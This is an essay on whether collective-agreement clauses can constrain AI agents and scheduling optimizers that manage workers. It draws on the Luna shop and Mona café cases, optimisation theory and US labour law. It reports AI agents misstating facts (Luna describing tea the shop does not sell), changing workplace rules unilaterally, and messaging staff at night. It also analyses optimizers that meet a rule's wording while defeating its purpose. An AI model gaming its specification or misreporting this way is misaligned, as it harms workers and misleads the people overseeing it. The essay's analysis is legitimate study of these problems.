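# Collective Agreements as Specifications for AI Agents That Manage People

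## Software that manages workers and the agreements that bind employers

A collective agreement is a contract between an employer, or an association of employers, and a union or another elected body of workers. It sets pay, hours and working conditions for the jobs it covers. Algorithmic management is the use of software to make or prepare managers' decisions, such as who works when, who gets which task, what a shift pays and who receives a warning. If an employer bound by an agreement lets software draw up schedules, the software has to find schedules that suit the employer and comply with the agreement. Until recently, a human manager stood between the software and the staff. In 2026, one company began to hand that manager's job to AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions on their own to pursue a goal.

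### From scheduling programs to AI agents

Management software is very common, but most of it does something much narrower than run a workplace. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey of managers in six countries, in which 74% said their firms used software for managerial tasks. The survey counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of fifteen tools, ranging from recording working time to sanctioning poor performance, and the tools did not have to contain AI. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* attributes the high rates to this broad definition, and gives a range from 40% of firms in Japan to 90% in the United States. Tools for sanctioning poor performance were far rarer, at 14% across all the countries.

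The list also includes scheduling, the task most directly related to what unions bargain over. Lynn and colleagues reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products and found programs that forecast customer demand, place breaks, recommend shifts and alert the manager when a schedule would break a rule. The manager enters the staff list and the rules, the program produces a roster, and the manager posts or changes it. The program does not decide that the shop needs another employee or message staff late at night.

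An AI agent can do both. It receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps, using tools its owner has connected to it, such as email, a telephone line or a payment card. The best-documented cases of agents in charge of people come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems by giving them real businesses to run. In April 2026 it put an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude, in charge of a leased shop. It gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a payment card, an internet connection and the task of turning the empty premises into a profitable store. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own name, lists staff schedules among the dozens of decisions it makes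 each day, most of them without human input. The post should be read with some caution, because Moneywise reported that Luna had explained to an interviewer why it stocked a certain tea, although the shop sells no tea.

Luna also wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but for months took no contractual step because the handbook was no longer in its memory. Staff at Andon Labs told the agent to search for its own policy and consider whether the worker was the right fit. It first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after a human prompted it further, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.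 People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The press called this the first firing by an AI, which overstates the agent's part. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

The second case is a café in Stockholm, which opened the same month under an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona was told to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details, and ask for new tools if needed. Mona advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two people. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, said that the pay was good but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for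 purchases out of his own pocket (The Express Tribune, *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm*, 2026). But he also called Mona "surprisingly a good boss" and said he had more freedom there than in other cafés he had worked in (Farrant, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, 2026).

The two businesses show one way a written rule can fail before anyone has looked for a loophole in it, though both are tiny and were set up by a company that publicises the results, so they cannot show how agents would treat staff in general. A scheduling program includes a rest rule in its calculation and applies it to every roster. An agent like Luna has to retrieve the text of the rule at the right moment, and Luna did not. This weakness may well fade as models improve. Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other models and found that the most advanced reached the same decision as Luna, while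 weaker ones hesitated more. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. He also warned that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. If he is right, the exact content of the rules will matter more over time as forgetting them becomes less of a problem.

### What a collective agreement is

The agent Luna changed its handbook on its own after a security camera showed an employee using a phone during a quiet spell, Moneywise reported. An employer cannot change a collective agreement alone, because the other side has to consent.

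For example, the union Hotell- och restaurangfacket (HRF) and the employers' association Visita signed a collective agreement for Swedish hotels and restaurants. HRF's *Kollektivavtal* (2025) runs from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2027 and has separate sections on working time, work schedules, overtime and extra pay for unsocial hours. It covers most employees in the industry, according to HRF's notice to members, *Avtalsnytt 7* (2025). A companion agreement for salaried staff applies to Visita's member companies and sets out how the two sides are to negotiate disputes over their legal rights under it.

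A statute applies to every employer within its scope, willing or not, until the legislature changes it, while a collective agreement applies only to employers that signed it or belong to an association that did. The carmaker Tesla's dispute with the Swedish metalworkers' union IF Metall illustrates this difference. By August 2026 the union had lost its fight to bring Tesla under a collective agreement. Dagens Arbete's *Tröstpris för IF Metall* (2026) reports that in the same month Sweden's Labour Court ordered the company to pay the union 30,000 kronor for reorganising its sales operation in the city of Umeå without informing the union in time. Tesla had a duty to inform the union because a statute requires it, but it is not bound by any terms on shifts or overtime that the union might have won through bargaining.

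An individual employment contract binds one worker and one employer. The employer usually drafts it, and an applicant can rarely change much. In many countries, the contract cannot legally set worse terms than the collective agreement that covers the job.

Some unions have begun to bargain over management software, but bargaining lags behind adoption. Feldbaum (2026) reports in *AI kommer i små steg* that 83 per cent of the local clubs of Unionen, a Swedish white-collar union, have seen AI introduced at work, and only 16 per cent have negotiated over it. For now, then, the negotiated rules that an AI agent would encounter are mostly the ordinary ones on hours, rest, overtime and notice, which unions and employers wrote for human managers to apply.

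### Rules as part of a specification

Suppose a café owner asks a program for next week's roster at the lowest possible wage bill. The wage bill is the objective, the quantity the program tries to minimize (or, for something like sales, maximize). The owner also sets constraints, which are conditions that every roster must meet, however cheap it is. Someone must stand behind the counter at every opening hour, nobody may work more than 40 hours, and anyone whose shift lasts longer than six hours gets a paid half-hour break. The objective and constraints together make up the specification, the full statement of what the program is to do. An optimizer is any system, whether a mathematical solver or an AI agent, that searches for the option that scores best on the objective. Here it sets aside every roster that breaks a constraint and looks for the cheapest of the rest.

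Suppose the cheapest roster gives one barista different days every week because that follows the sales forecast most closely, and she can no longer arrange childcare. The wage bill does not include her childcare, and no constraint requires regular days, so her trouble is a side effect, meaning a harm that the objective does not count and the constraints do not forbid.

The program might also split a twelve-hour day into two shifts of five hours and fifty-five minutes, with ten minutes between them. Neither shift passes six hours, so the café owes the barista no paid break. This is specification gaming, because the roster meets the wording of the break rule but defeats its purpose. The owner could add a rule that two shifts less than an hour apart count as one. The program would then search for the cheapest roster that also meets the new rule, and might place the shifts exactly an hour apart.

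The two problems need different remedies. The childcare problem calls for a new rule, or for an objective that accounts for more than wages. A rule on split shifts already exists, so somebody has to word it better or insist that it be applied as intended.

A human manager could think of the ten-minute gap too, but can compare far fewer rosters than a program can. Assigning one of ten baristas to each of fourteen shifts gives a hundred trillion possible rosters before any rule applies. A manager working by hand tries a handful and stops at one that people can live with. If a program's objective is to minimise the wage bill, its comparison gives no weight to whether people can live with the roster.

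Mona's messages at night look like a side effect of this kind, though nothing suggests that they earned the café any money. Brooks notes that contacting staff outside working hours goes against workplace custom in Sweden, and the instructions he describes don't cover it. A clause forbidding such contact would have turned the custom into a constraint. Bargaining is one way to obtain such clauses, and it draws on people who know from experience which customs a newcomer would miss.

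### The question, and where evidence can come from

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the rules in a collective agreement can constrain an optimizing system without leaving it free to cause harm that the wording permits. Such a test would give an AI agent a workforce to manage, with a real union contract as its specification, and record what happens to the workers. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns rules that legislators or regulators wrote.

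Legal rules on working time are a reasonable substitute for collective agreements in one respect, because agreements contain the same kinds of rule. Fair workweek laws, which several US cities and one state have passed, require advance notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes. Duty-time limits cap how long people such as pilots may stay at work and set the rest they must have afterwards. The origin of a rule also makes no difference to the search for a roster. A requirement of eleven hours between shifts excludes the same rosters whether it comes from a statute or a collective agreement.

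Researchers have measured the effects of laws more often than those of agreements because laws are easier to study. A law takes effect on a known date for many employers at once, and researchers can usually find a city without the law for comparison. An agreement may cover a single firm, and a new one tends to change pay, hours and much else on the same day, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one clause.

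The comparison is weakest on what happens after an optimizer finds a gap. Workers' representatives negotiate a collective agreement and can enforce and reopen it. A union could respond to the ten-minute break between shifts by filing a grievance, taking the case to a neutral arbitrator where the agreement provides for one, and demanding new wording at the next negotiation. Workers who have only a statute must persuade an agency or a court, or wait for the legislature to act. Studies of laws are therefore probably a better guide to which gaps an optimizer will find than to how long those gaps will stay open.

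How much the union's position helps depends on whether anyone notices the pattern, and they may not when software produces the schedules. In the OECD's survey, 27% of the managers who used such tools named the difficulty of following the software's logic as a problem, and workers generally see less of that logic than managers do. Pace matters too, because a program that issues one roster a week will issue about a hundred during the two-year term of the Swedish hospitality agreement.

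## What optimisation theory says about rules as constraints

The café owner's request for the cheapest roster that obeys the rules has a standard form in mathematics. Let x stand for a roster, meaning a complete list of who works when, and let c(x) be its cost. Each rule, numbered i, has a quantity gᵢ(x) that the program can calculate from the roster and a limit bᵢ that this quantity may not exceed. The program then has to

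minimise c(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every rule i.

For the 40-hour cap, g is a worker's rostered hours and b is 40. A minimum takes the same form with the signs reversed, so "at least eleven hours of rest" becomes −(rest hours) ≤ −11. Clauses on hours, rest and notice translate easily into this form, but a duty to treat staff fairly does not until somebody specifies how to calculate fairness from a roster.

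### Why the best roster tends to sit on the limits

A rule changes the optimizer's answer only when it raises the employer's costs by excluding cheaper rosters. The cheapest roster left usually lies right at the edge of what the rule permits. If it lay well inside, the optimizer could save money by moving closer to the edge without breaking the rule. In linear problems, where the cost and all the rules are weighted sums, there is normally a best solution at a corner, where several limits meet. Rosters consist of whole people and whole shifts, so the answer may stop just short of a limit, but it still tends to lie close to one.

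A human manager who must give eleven hours of rest between shifts may well give thirteen on most nights, out of habit or to keep a margin for error. An optimiser will give exactly eleven wherever a shorter gap saves money. Workers can therefore lose two hours of rest when a program takes over the roster, even though nobody has broken or changed the agreement.

A rule's shadow price measures how strongly it holds the optimizer back. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of a manual for optimisation software, defines it as the rate at which the best achievable cost changes as a limit moves slightly. Say an agreement lets the café fill at most 20 hours a week with trainees, who earn $12 an hour instead of $16. If the café could use more trainee hours than that, each extra permitted hour would save $4, so the cap has a shadow price of $4. If it has only 12 hours of work suitable for trainees,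 the cap makes no difference and its shadow price is zero. A union could use shadow prices as an indication of which clauses the employer gains most by loosening or getting round. But they hold only for small changes and for the demand of a particular week.

This model gives a side effect such as the barista's childcare trouble a weight of zero, so the program returns the harmful roster if it is a cent cheaper, however great the harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: an optimizer whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Neth then asks when that does real damage, starting from a theorem that two Berkeley researchers proved.

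### Objectives that leave out part of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with attributes that people value. More of each is better, each has a lowest possible level, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. A robot receives an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective for as long as it can. Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

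They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective can include only two of these. Total value rises at first, because the early trade-offs are worth making. It then levels off and falls below where it began, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

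Hitting the minimum is not always a disaster. A second theorem shows that, for any objective that leaves something out, the loss can grow arbitrarily large if moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad, and if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

Neth finds this too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, total value is the sum of two things, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Resources limit them to combinations in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither can go below zero. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, total value has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, total value has risen slightly, despite the loss of all beauty. "The lower bound rescues us," he writes, because beauty cannot fall below zero. He also objects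 that the theorem excludes any scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although the same failure occurs on such scales. He proposes a simpler condition, which is that some attribute the objective leaves out starts above its minimum, and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start. When this condition holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

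These models contain no collective agreement, but a negotiated minimum fits into them because it raises the lower bound of an attribute. Adding one to Neth's example shows how much the level of the minimum matters. With 3 of each attribute at the start, total value is 6. If beauty may not fall below 1, the robot pushes it down to 1 and total value drops to about 5.2. If the minimum is 2.5, the robot pushes beauty down to 2.5, but total value rises to about 6.3, close to the best possible 6.6.

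So the theorem has much less force for matters that the parties have turned into constraints, provided that they set the limits close to the conditions people need, but it still applies fully to matters that nobody thought to write down, which have only their natural minimum. It also assumes that every attribute competes for resources. If regular working days use none of the café's resources, nothing pushes them to the minimum, and they will vary at random. The theorem describes where a long and complete optimisation ends, but not how soon. A program that re-solves the same roster problem every week may get there in the first week, while an agent that tries one change at a time may take years.

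An alternative to limits is to put the workers' interests into the objective, with suitable weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines objectives that include everything people value but weight it wrongly. In its example, an AI agent runs a restaurant kitchen and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Any outcome in which neither can improve without loss to the other is the best outcome under some such objective. That includes the extreme at which the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. A minimum level of satisfaction would exclude that extreme whatever the weights, which is a good reason to use constraints rather than rely on a well-meant objective. The paper's theorem proves that bad weightings exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it doesn't give the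 probability of ending up with one.

The harm from pushing an imperfect measure hard also depends on how the measure goes wrong. According to a result summarised in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as very large gaps between the measure and the real goal become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest-scoring options are increasingly those that the measure overrates most. In rostering, a wage bill that is slightly wrong for every roster does little damage, but one that is right for almost all rosters and makes a few look far better than they are is dangerous, because a thorough search will find those few.

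Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most pessimistic argument of this kind in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Any contract short enough to read would contain far too little. But their result applies to extraordinarily capable agents, and they note that most known cases of gamed objectives have been benign and that designers could typically fix them. The result also covers only objectives based solely on outcomes, while many clauses in an agreement govern conduct, such as a ban on messaging staff at night, which applies whether or not the message does any good.

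### Hard rules and priced rules

The limits so far have been hard rules, so a roster that breaks one is rejected however much it would save. Many workplace rules are priced instead, meaning an employer may depart from them by paying. Overtime premiums and predictability pay often work this way. In the model, a priced rule adds a term to the cost c(x), so the program minimises c(x) + p·v(x), where v(x) counts the departures from the rule and p is the price of each.

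Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the weight on a penalty corresponds to the multiplier on an implied constraint. In well-behaved problems, a price above the rule's shadow price produces the same roster as a hard rule, because every departure costs more than it saves. If the price is below the shadow price, the program departs from the rule and incurs the charge. The shadow price moves with demand, but an agreement may fix p for years, so a price that deters late changes in a quiet February can be too low to deter them in December.

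Hard rules can leave the program with no valid roster, for example when three baristas fall ill on the same morning. Somebody then has to override a rule on terms that nobody negotiated. A priced rule sets those terms in advance and compensates the worker.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that a price can weaken a rule. It reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres' contracts gave the closing time as 4 p.m. but did not say what would happen if parents came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late pick-ups at those six rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the average over the last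 four weeks was nearly 19. Late pick-ups did not change noticeably at the other four centres.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the original contract was incomplete. Parents did not know what a centre might do if they came late too often, so they were careful. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, at a time when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 an hour. The researchers concede that a very large fine would have kept everyone punctual.

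*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the earlier study with records for each family, and again found that lateness rose with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. Other researchers later described the day-care case to people in an online survey, and found instead that respondents said they would be late less often with a fine and returned to their earlier answers once it was gone. Survey answers about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than parents' behaviour at real ones, but two studies by one team in one country do not establish that small fines generally backfire.

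A cost-minimising program cannot react as those parents did, because raising p never increases the number of departures in its cheapest roster. But the people who set up the program can. Once an agreement puts a price on late changes, a manager who used to avoid them because they seemed unfair may enter the price and let the program make a late change whenever that lowers the total cost. Experiments would be needed to show whether an AI agent behaves more like the program or the parents.

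### A Saturday shift

A small example shows how a price, a consent form and a search for the lowest cost interact. A café pays $16 an hour for a four-hour Saturday shift, so each worker costs $64. It is equally likely to need three workers or five, and learns which only on the day. Anyone it calls in at the last minute is entitled to an extra hour's wages, $16, as predictability pay.

Rostering five people costs 5 × $64 = $320, whether or not the day is busy. Rostering three costs $192. Calling in two more on busy days, at $80 each, adds $160 on half of all Saturdays, or $80 on average. The average total is then $272, which is 15% less than rostering five. Rostering four and calling in one when necessary costs $296 on average, so the program rosters three.

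The extra pay would have to exceed $64 per call-in to change that, which is a whole shift's wages on top of the ordinary pay. Two call-ins on half of all Saturdays average one per Saturday, so with extra pay of p the cost is $256 + p, which reaches $320 when p is $64. This $64 is also the shadow price of a hard ban on call-ins, since allowing one per Saturday on average saves the café $64 before any extra pay. The predictability pay of $16 is only a quarter of that, so it gives the worker something for the inconvenience but doesn't prevent the call-ins.

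Suppose the rules also let a worker's recorded consent waive the extra pay, as real fair workweek laws do for some changes. If the café collects signatures when it hires people, p no longer affects its costs. Calling in two workers then costs $256 on average, whether the extra pay is $16, $64 or $1,000. If a union raised the rate but left the waiver in place, it would only make the signatures more valuable to the café. They save it $16 a Saturday at the old rate and $64 at any rate of $64 or more, so the café would probably put more pressure on workers to sign.

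The two people who are not on the roster would earn $64 every Saturday if they had a firm place on it. As call-ins they average $40 with the extra pay and $32 without it. Either way they have to keep every Saturday free, which the café's costs don't reflect. The example assumes that people always come when the café calls. If they could refuse without consequences, the café would risk being short-staffed on its busiest days, and a fixed roster of five would look better.

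### What happens when the union closes a gap

If the union removes the waiver, the program switches to the next cheapest roster, as it did with the split shifts. The table shows four such repairs at the café and includes two options that the first calculation left out.

| What the café does | Average cost | Change in the rules that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosters three, calls in two on busy days with consent on file | $256 | Consent no longer waives the extra pay |
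| Rosters three, calls in two on busy days with $16 extra each | $272 | The extra pay rises above $64 |
| Rosters five, sends two home after 90 minutes on quiet days | $280 | Anyone sent home gets the whole shift's pay |
| Rosters three, hires two agency workers at $24 an hour on busy days | $288 | No agency workers on these shifts |
| Rosters five and keeps them | $320 | |

The break-even figure of $64 is right only if the café's only choices are calling people in and rostering five. If it can also send people home early, any extra pay above $24 ends the call-ins, and the café sends people home early instead. So even if the records show that call-ins have stopped, the extra pay may only have replaced one problem with another.

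AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, explains that when designers penalise one kind of behaviour, the next-best option may be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. According to *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the same problem, the replacement may be "just as dangerous". This does not require any ill will towards the rule, because options that resemble the banned one tend to save money for the same reason and so rank next.

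The repairs do some good, because each one shrinks the café's saving over a fixed roster of five, from $64 to $48, $40, $32 and finally nothing. But an option that saves the café less can harm workers more. When the café turns to an agency, the two workers whom the union set out to protect lose all their Saturday pay, which had averaged $32 under the waiver. A union that repairs one clause at a time should therefore work out which option the program will choose next. It may do better with one broad clause than with several narrow ones. A rule that anyone the café wants available on Saturday gets a full shift's pay would deal with the first three rows at once, though not with the agency.

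### When constraints are enough

The Saturday shift is a hard case for constraints, because uncertain demand gives the employer a strong reason to move the risk onto staff, and the employer has several ways to do so. Constraints work much better where the possible harms are few, the program can measure them, and a rule covers each one. Rest between shifts comes close to meeting these conditions, because the program can read it from the roster as a single number, and most ways of shortening it show up in that number.

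A gap in the rules also does no harm if the employer gains nothing by using it. If the agency charged $32 an hour, hiring its workers on busy days would cost $320 on average, the same as rostering five, and the union would not need the clause on agency staff. The parties to an agreement therefore need to find only the profitable rosters, not every conceivable one. They could look for these by running the employer's own program on a draft clause and checking the rosters it produces. This works best for a scheduling program with a fixed list of possible actions. An AI agent that can hire, negotiate and write to people has options that such a test would not cover.

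The parties can also correct what they missed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot with an incomplete objective can still make steady improvements if people revise the objective at regular intervals. Their proof requires that the robot does not waste resources, so that it harms people only where this serves its objective. It also requires that the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond. Renegotiation looks slow by that standard, and a grievance procedure that can suspend a practice within days looks much better.

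Neth doubts that people can do what the proof requires. They would have to know how much each attribute matters at every moment, and they used a simplified objective because they could not measure all of that. He considers a more modest procedure, in which people stop optimising when things get worse, look for a better objective and start again. They would only have to notice the decline. Even that can be hard when effects are slow or have several causes, but staff who live with a roster are well placed to notice, and a union gives them a way to report it.

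### Penalties for side effects in general

Each of these remedies depends on somebody identifying the harm, before or after it happens. Some AI researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising side effects in general. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the robot leaves unchanged every attribute that its objective omits, then any gain in a correctly weighted objective is a real gain. But it is hard to make a robot leave things unchanged when nobody has listed them.

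The usual proposal gives the agent a score of R − λ·d, where R is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The proposals differ mainly in how they measure d. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) counts the situations that could have been reached from the baseline but no longer can be, so breaking a vase is penalised more than moving it. A related measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, because actions that greatly affect many goals probably also affect the ones people care about.

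A penalty of this kind could protect the barista's regular days without any clause about them. If last month's roster were the baseline, each change of day would count against the new roster. Lindner and colleagues identify several weaknesses in such penalties, most of which would also apply to rosters. One is that doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. Their example is a car on a motorway, and a shop without a roster has the same problem on a smaller scale. Using past rosters as the baseline avoids this but preserves whatever was wrong with them.

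The penalty also treats good and bad effects alike. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste, so it may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. A rostering program penalised for each changed shift would count a day off that a worker asked for the same as a change that leaves her without childcare, and it might make one devastating change to avoid three trivial ones.

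Some penalties give the agent an incentive to undo its own work. In another of their examples, a robot earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts it back on the belt because the penalty compares the outcome with a baseline in which the vase breaks. Researchers have found a baseline that removes this incentive, but it also removes the agent's incentive to clean up after itself, for instance by closing a door it had to open.

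The weight λ is hard to set because the agent does nothing if λ is too large and does harm if it is too small. The useful range can be so narrow that a designer who lowers λ step by step misses it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent operates, and offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Such a guarantee is more useful to an employer with thousands of shifts than to a worker whose shift is one of the violations. Even with an adjustable λ, the agent will make a late change and accept the penalty if the change saves enough money, just as the café pays its $16.

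A different approach is to search less hard. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the options instead of taking the best one. If only a handful of rosters exploit a gap in the agreement, a quantilizer will seldom pick one. It would help much less on the café's Saturday, because a large share of the cheap rosters rely on call-ins.

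## What labour law says about reading a collective agreement

The café's program treats the rules as a complete list of limits, so it may choose any roster they don't exclude. American labour law treated an agreement's omissions differently in a 1960 dispute, which was much like the one that would follow if the café replaced its call-ins with agency staff.

The Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company carried steel by barge, and its own employees maintained the barges at a terminal in Alabama. Between 1956 and 1958, the number of workers covered by the union's agreement fell from 42 to 23, partly because the company gave maintenance work to outside firms. Those firms hired some of the laid-off men at lower wages, some of whom worked on Warrior's barges again. No clause expressly banned contracting out, and the agreement excluded "matters which are strictly a function of management" from arbitration.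 The company refused to arbitrate, and two lower courts sided with it.

In *United Steelworkers of America v. Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. It called a collective agreement "more than a contract" and described it as a generalized code for cases that its drafters could not wholly foresee. The Court held that judges must send a grievance to arbitration unless they can say "with positive assurance" that the arbitration clause does not cover it. It left an arbitrator to decide whether Warrior had broken the agreement, and the arbitrator could find an unwritten limit on contracting out.

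### Why the text is incomplete

The Court took much of its reasoning from Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor. In the passage it quoted, Cox argued that the contract's words cannot be the only source of rights because a plant has "too many people, too many problems, too many unforeseeable contingencies". All its rules would not fit into fifteen pages, or even fifty. Competent negotiators know this, so Cox thought a reader should assume they meant the text to work together with the "common law of the shop" unless they plainly said otherwise. *The Legal Nature of Collective Bargaining Agreements* (Cox, 1958) had traced this private legal system to a time when unions and employers settled their disputes outside the courts because the law did not meet their needs.

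Negotiators also leave gaps because they have to settle, and they are often vague on the hardest questions. A supplier who dislikes a customer's terms can find another customer, but an employer and its union already have a relationship, and failure to agree may mean a strike. Harry Shulman, a law professor who also arbitrated disputes at Ford, observed that some provisions set objective criteria that can be applied almost automatically, others set standards that call for judgement, and some only postpone a problem with an expression of hope. Unlike objective criteria, a standard such as "just cause" for dismissal is hard to write into a program, and so is an expression of hope.

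David Feller, who argued the Warrior case for the union, developed these ideas furthest in his 1973 article "A General Theory of the Collective Bargaining Agreement". He treated the agreement as a statute for the workplace, and arbitration as a substitute for a strike, whereas other lawyers saw it as a substitute for a lawsuit. On this theory, only the union and the employer hold contractual rights. If they have kept an issue out of arbitration, no court should decide it either, so the employer's decision stands unless the union has kept the right to strike over it. In *Revisiting Three "Classics"*, Feller (1994) still thought the theory correct but admitted that no court had ever accepted it. The Supreme Court continued to treat employees as having their own contract rights. Summers (1993), in *The Trilogy and Its Offspring*, argued that contract law would guide judges better than the Court's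 language about the role of arbitration. So American law accepts that an arbitrator may look beyond the text, but not Feller's larger claim that the agreement is a different kind of law.

### What fills the gaps

Arbitrators have most often looked to past practice. Richard Mittenthal, in *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements* (1961), defined it as "the understood and accepted way of doing things" over a long period. For a practice to count, people must have responded to the same circumstances in the same way many times, and both employees and supervisors must have known about that response and regarded it as right.

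In one of his examples, an agreement promises premium pay for "any work over eight hours in a day". An employee works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday and, at the supervisor's request, from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday. If "day" means a calendar day, the employee has worked eight hours each day and gets no premium. If it means the 24 hours from the employee's usual starting time, the day that begins on Monday runs until 8 a.m. on Tuesday and includes ten hours of work, two of which earn the premium. The wording supports either reading, so an arbitrator would ask how the plant had paid for such shifts before.

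Practice also helps define vague standards such as just cause. Mittenthal doubted that a plant that had always overlooked lateness of under five minutes would have just cause to discipline anyone for it without first announcing a change. If a union contract had covered Luna's shop, the worker dismissed after months of lateness could have made a similar argument, though a weaker one, because Luna had issued warnings.

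Past practice is harder to use where no clause exists. In a 1952 award at Ford, Shulman held that a practice binds the employer only if it rests on mutual agreement. Methods that managers chose for their own convenience are "merely present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things", and managers may change them. In *The Ever-Present Past*, Mittenthal (1994) supposed that arbitrators would enforce a long-standing paid lunch period but not a long-standing 8 a.m. start, and would disagree about a yearly Thanksgiving turkey. The barista's regular days look more like the 8 a.m. start. Past practice is therefore a better defence against specification gaming, where a clause exists and the parties dispute its meaning, than against side effects.

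Good faith has the same limitation. American law implies a duty to perform contracts in good faith, and a party can breach it by evading the spirit of a bargain while keeping to its wording. The ten-minute gap between two shifts fits that description well. But the union has to identify a bargain that the employer evaded, and the two sides never bargained over the barista's childcare.

A separate duty, in force since 1935, requires employers to bargain in good faith. According to *The Collective Bargaining Process*, the two senators most responsible for the law disagreed about what it meant. Its sponsor, Robert Wagner, thought an employer would have to make "every reasonable effort to reach an agreement". The current law does not require either side to concede anything.

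The duty to bargain continues while a contract is in force. An employer generally has to bargain before it changes hours or working conditions, unless the contract already settles the matter or the union has given up its right to bargain over it. A union can therefore demand talks when a new program starts changing workers' schedules, without waiting for the contract to expire. But if the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually make the change. Shulman (1955), in *Reason, Contract, and Law in Labor Relations*, warned that legal rulings on what the parties must bargain about tend to become the most that either side can ask for in practice.

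### What keeps the gaps open

Employers responded by changing the contracts. A typical management-rights clause reserves to the company every right to run the business, except where an express and specific provision takes one away. This reverses Cox's presumption, because the employer keeps any right the contract doesn't mention. In *Labor*, Alberts and Sachar (1960) summarised the law professor Nathan Feinsinger's view that an employer who demanded complete control through such a clause was refusing to recognise the union's right to take part.

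A zipper clause also closes the contract to further bargaining. In the example given in *Past Practice*, a guide from MCO, a union of Michigan prison staff, both sides acknowledge that they had every opportunity to raise any subject and that the results are "solely embodied in this agreement". MCO says that such language makes grievances based on past practice harder to win. Mittenthal quotes a General Electric contract that rules out all implied obligations. A ten-minute paid wash-up at the end of each shift might have been enforceable in 1960, but it would not be enforceable under that contract. A contract between a car-parts maker and the United Automobile Workers abolished every practice that it did not spell out.

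Arbitrators also came to give more weight to the written words. In 1961 Mittenthal expected that a practice both sides accepted could override even clear wording. In a second paper, given as a talk in 1993, he thought that most arbitrators would follow the words. Some courts enforce this view. The Fifth Circuit (1995), a federal appeals court, repeated its rule that it will not respect an arbitrator's action that contradicts express terms of the contract. *The Two Sources of Past Practice*, a guide published by the state of Montana, notes that people quote Mittenthal's second paper far less often than the first. Anyone who reads only the first will overestimate how much protection unwritten custom now gives.

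Contracts meanwhile grew from 30 pages to 100, or from 50 to 200, as the parties wrote their customs down. More written rules give a programmer more constraints to use directly. But if the same contract also has a strict zipper clause, it comes very close to what the café's program assumes it is, a list of constraints where everything else is allowed.

### A split shift goes to arbitration

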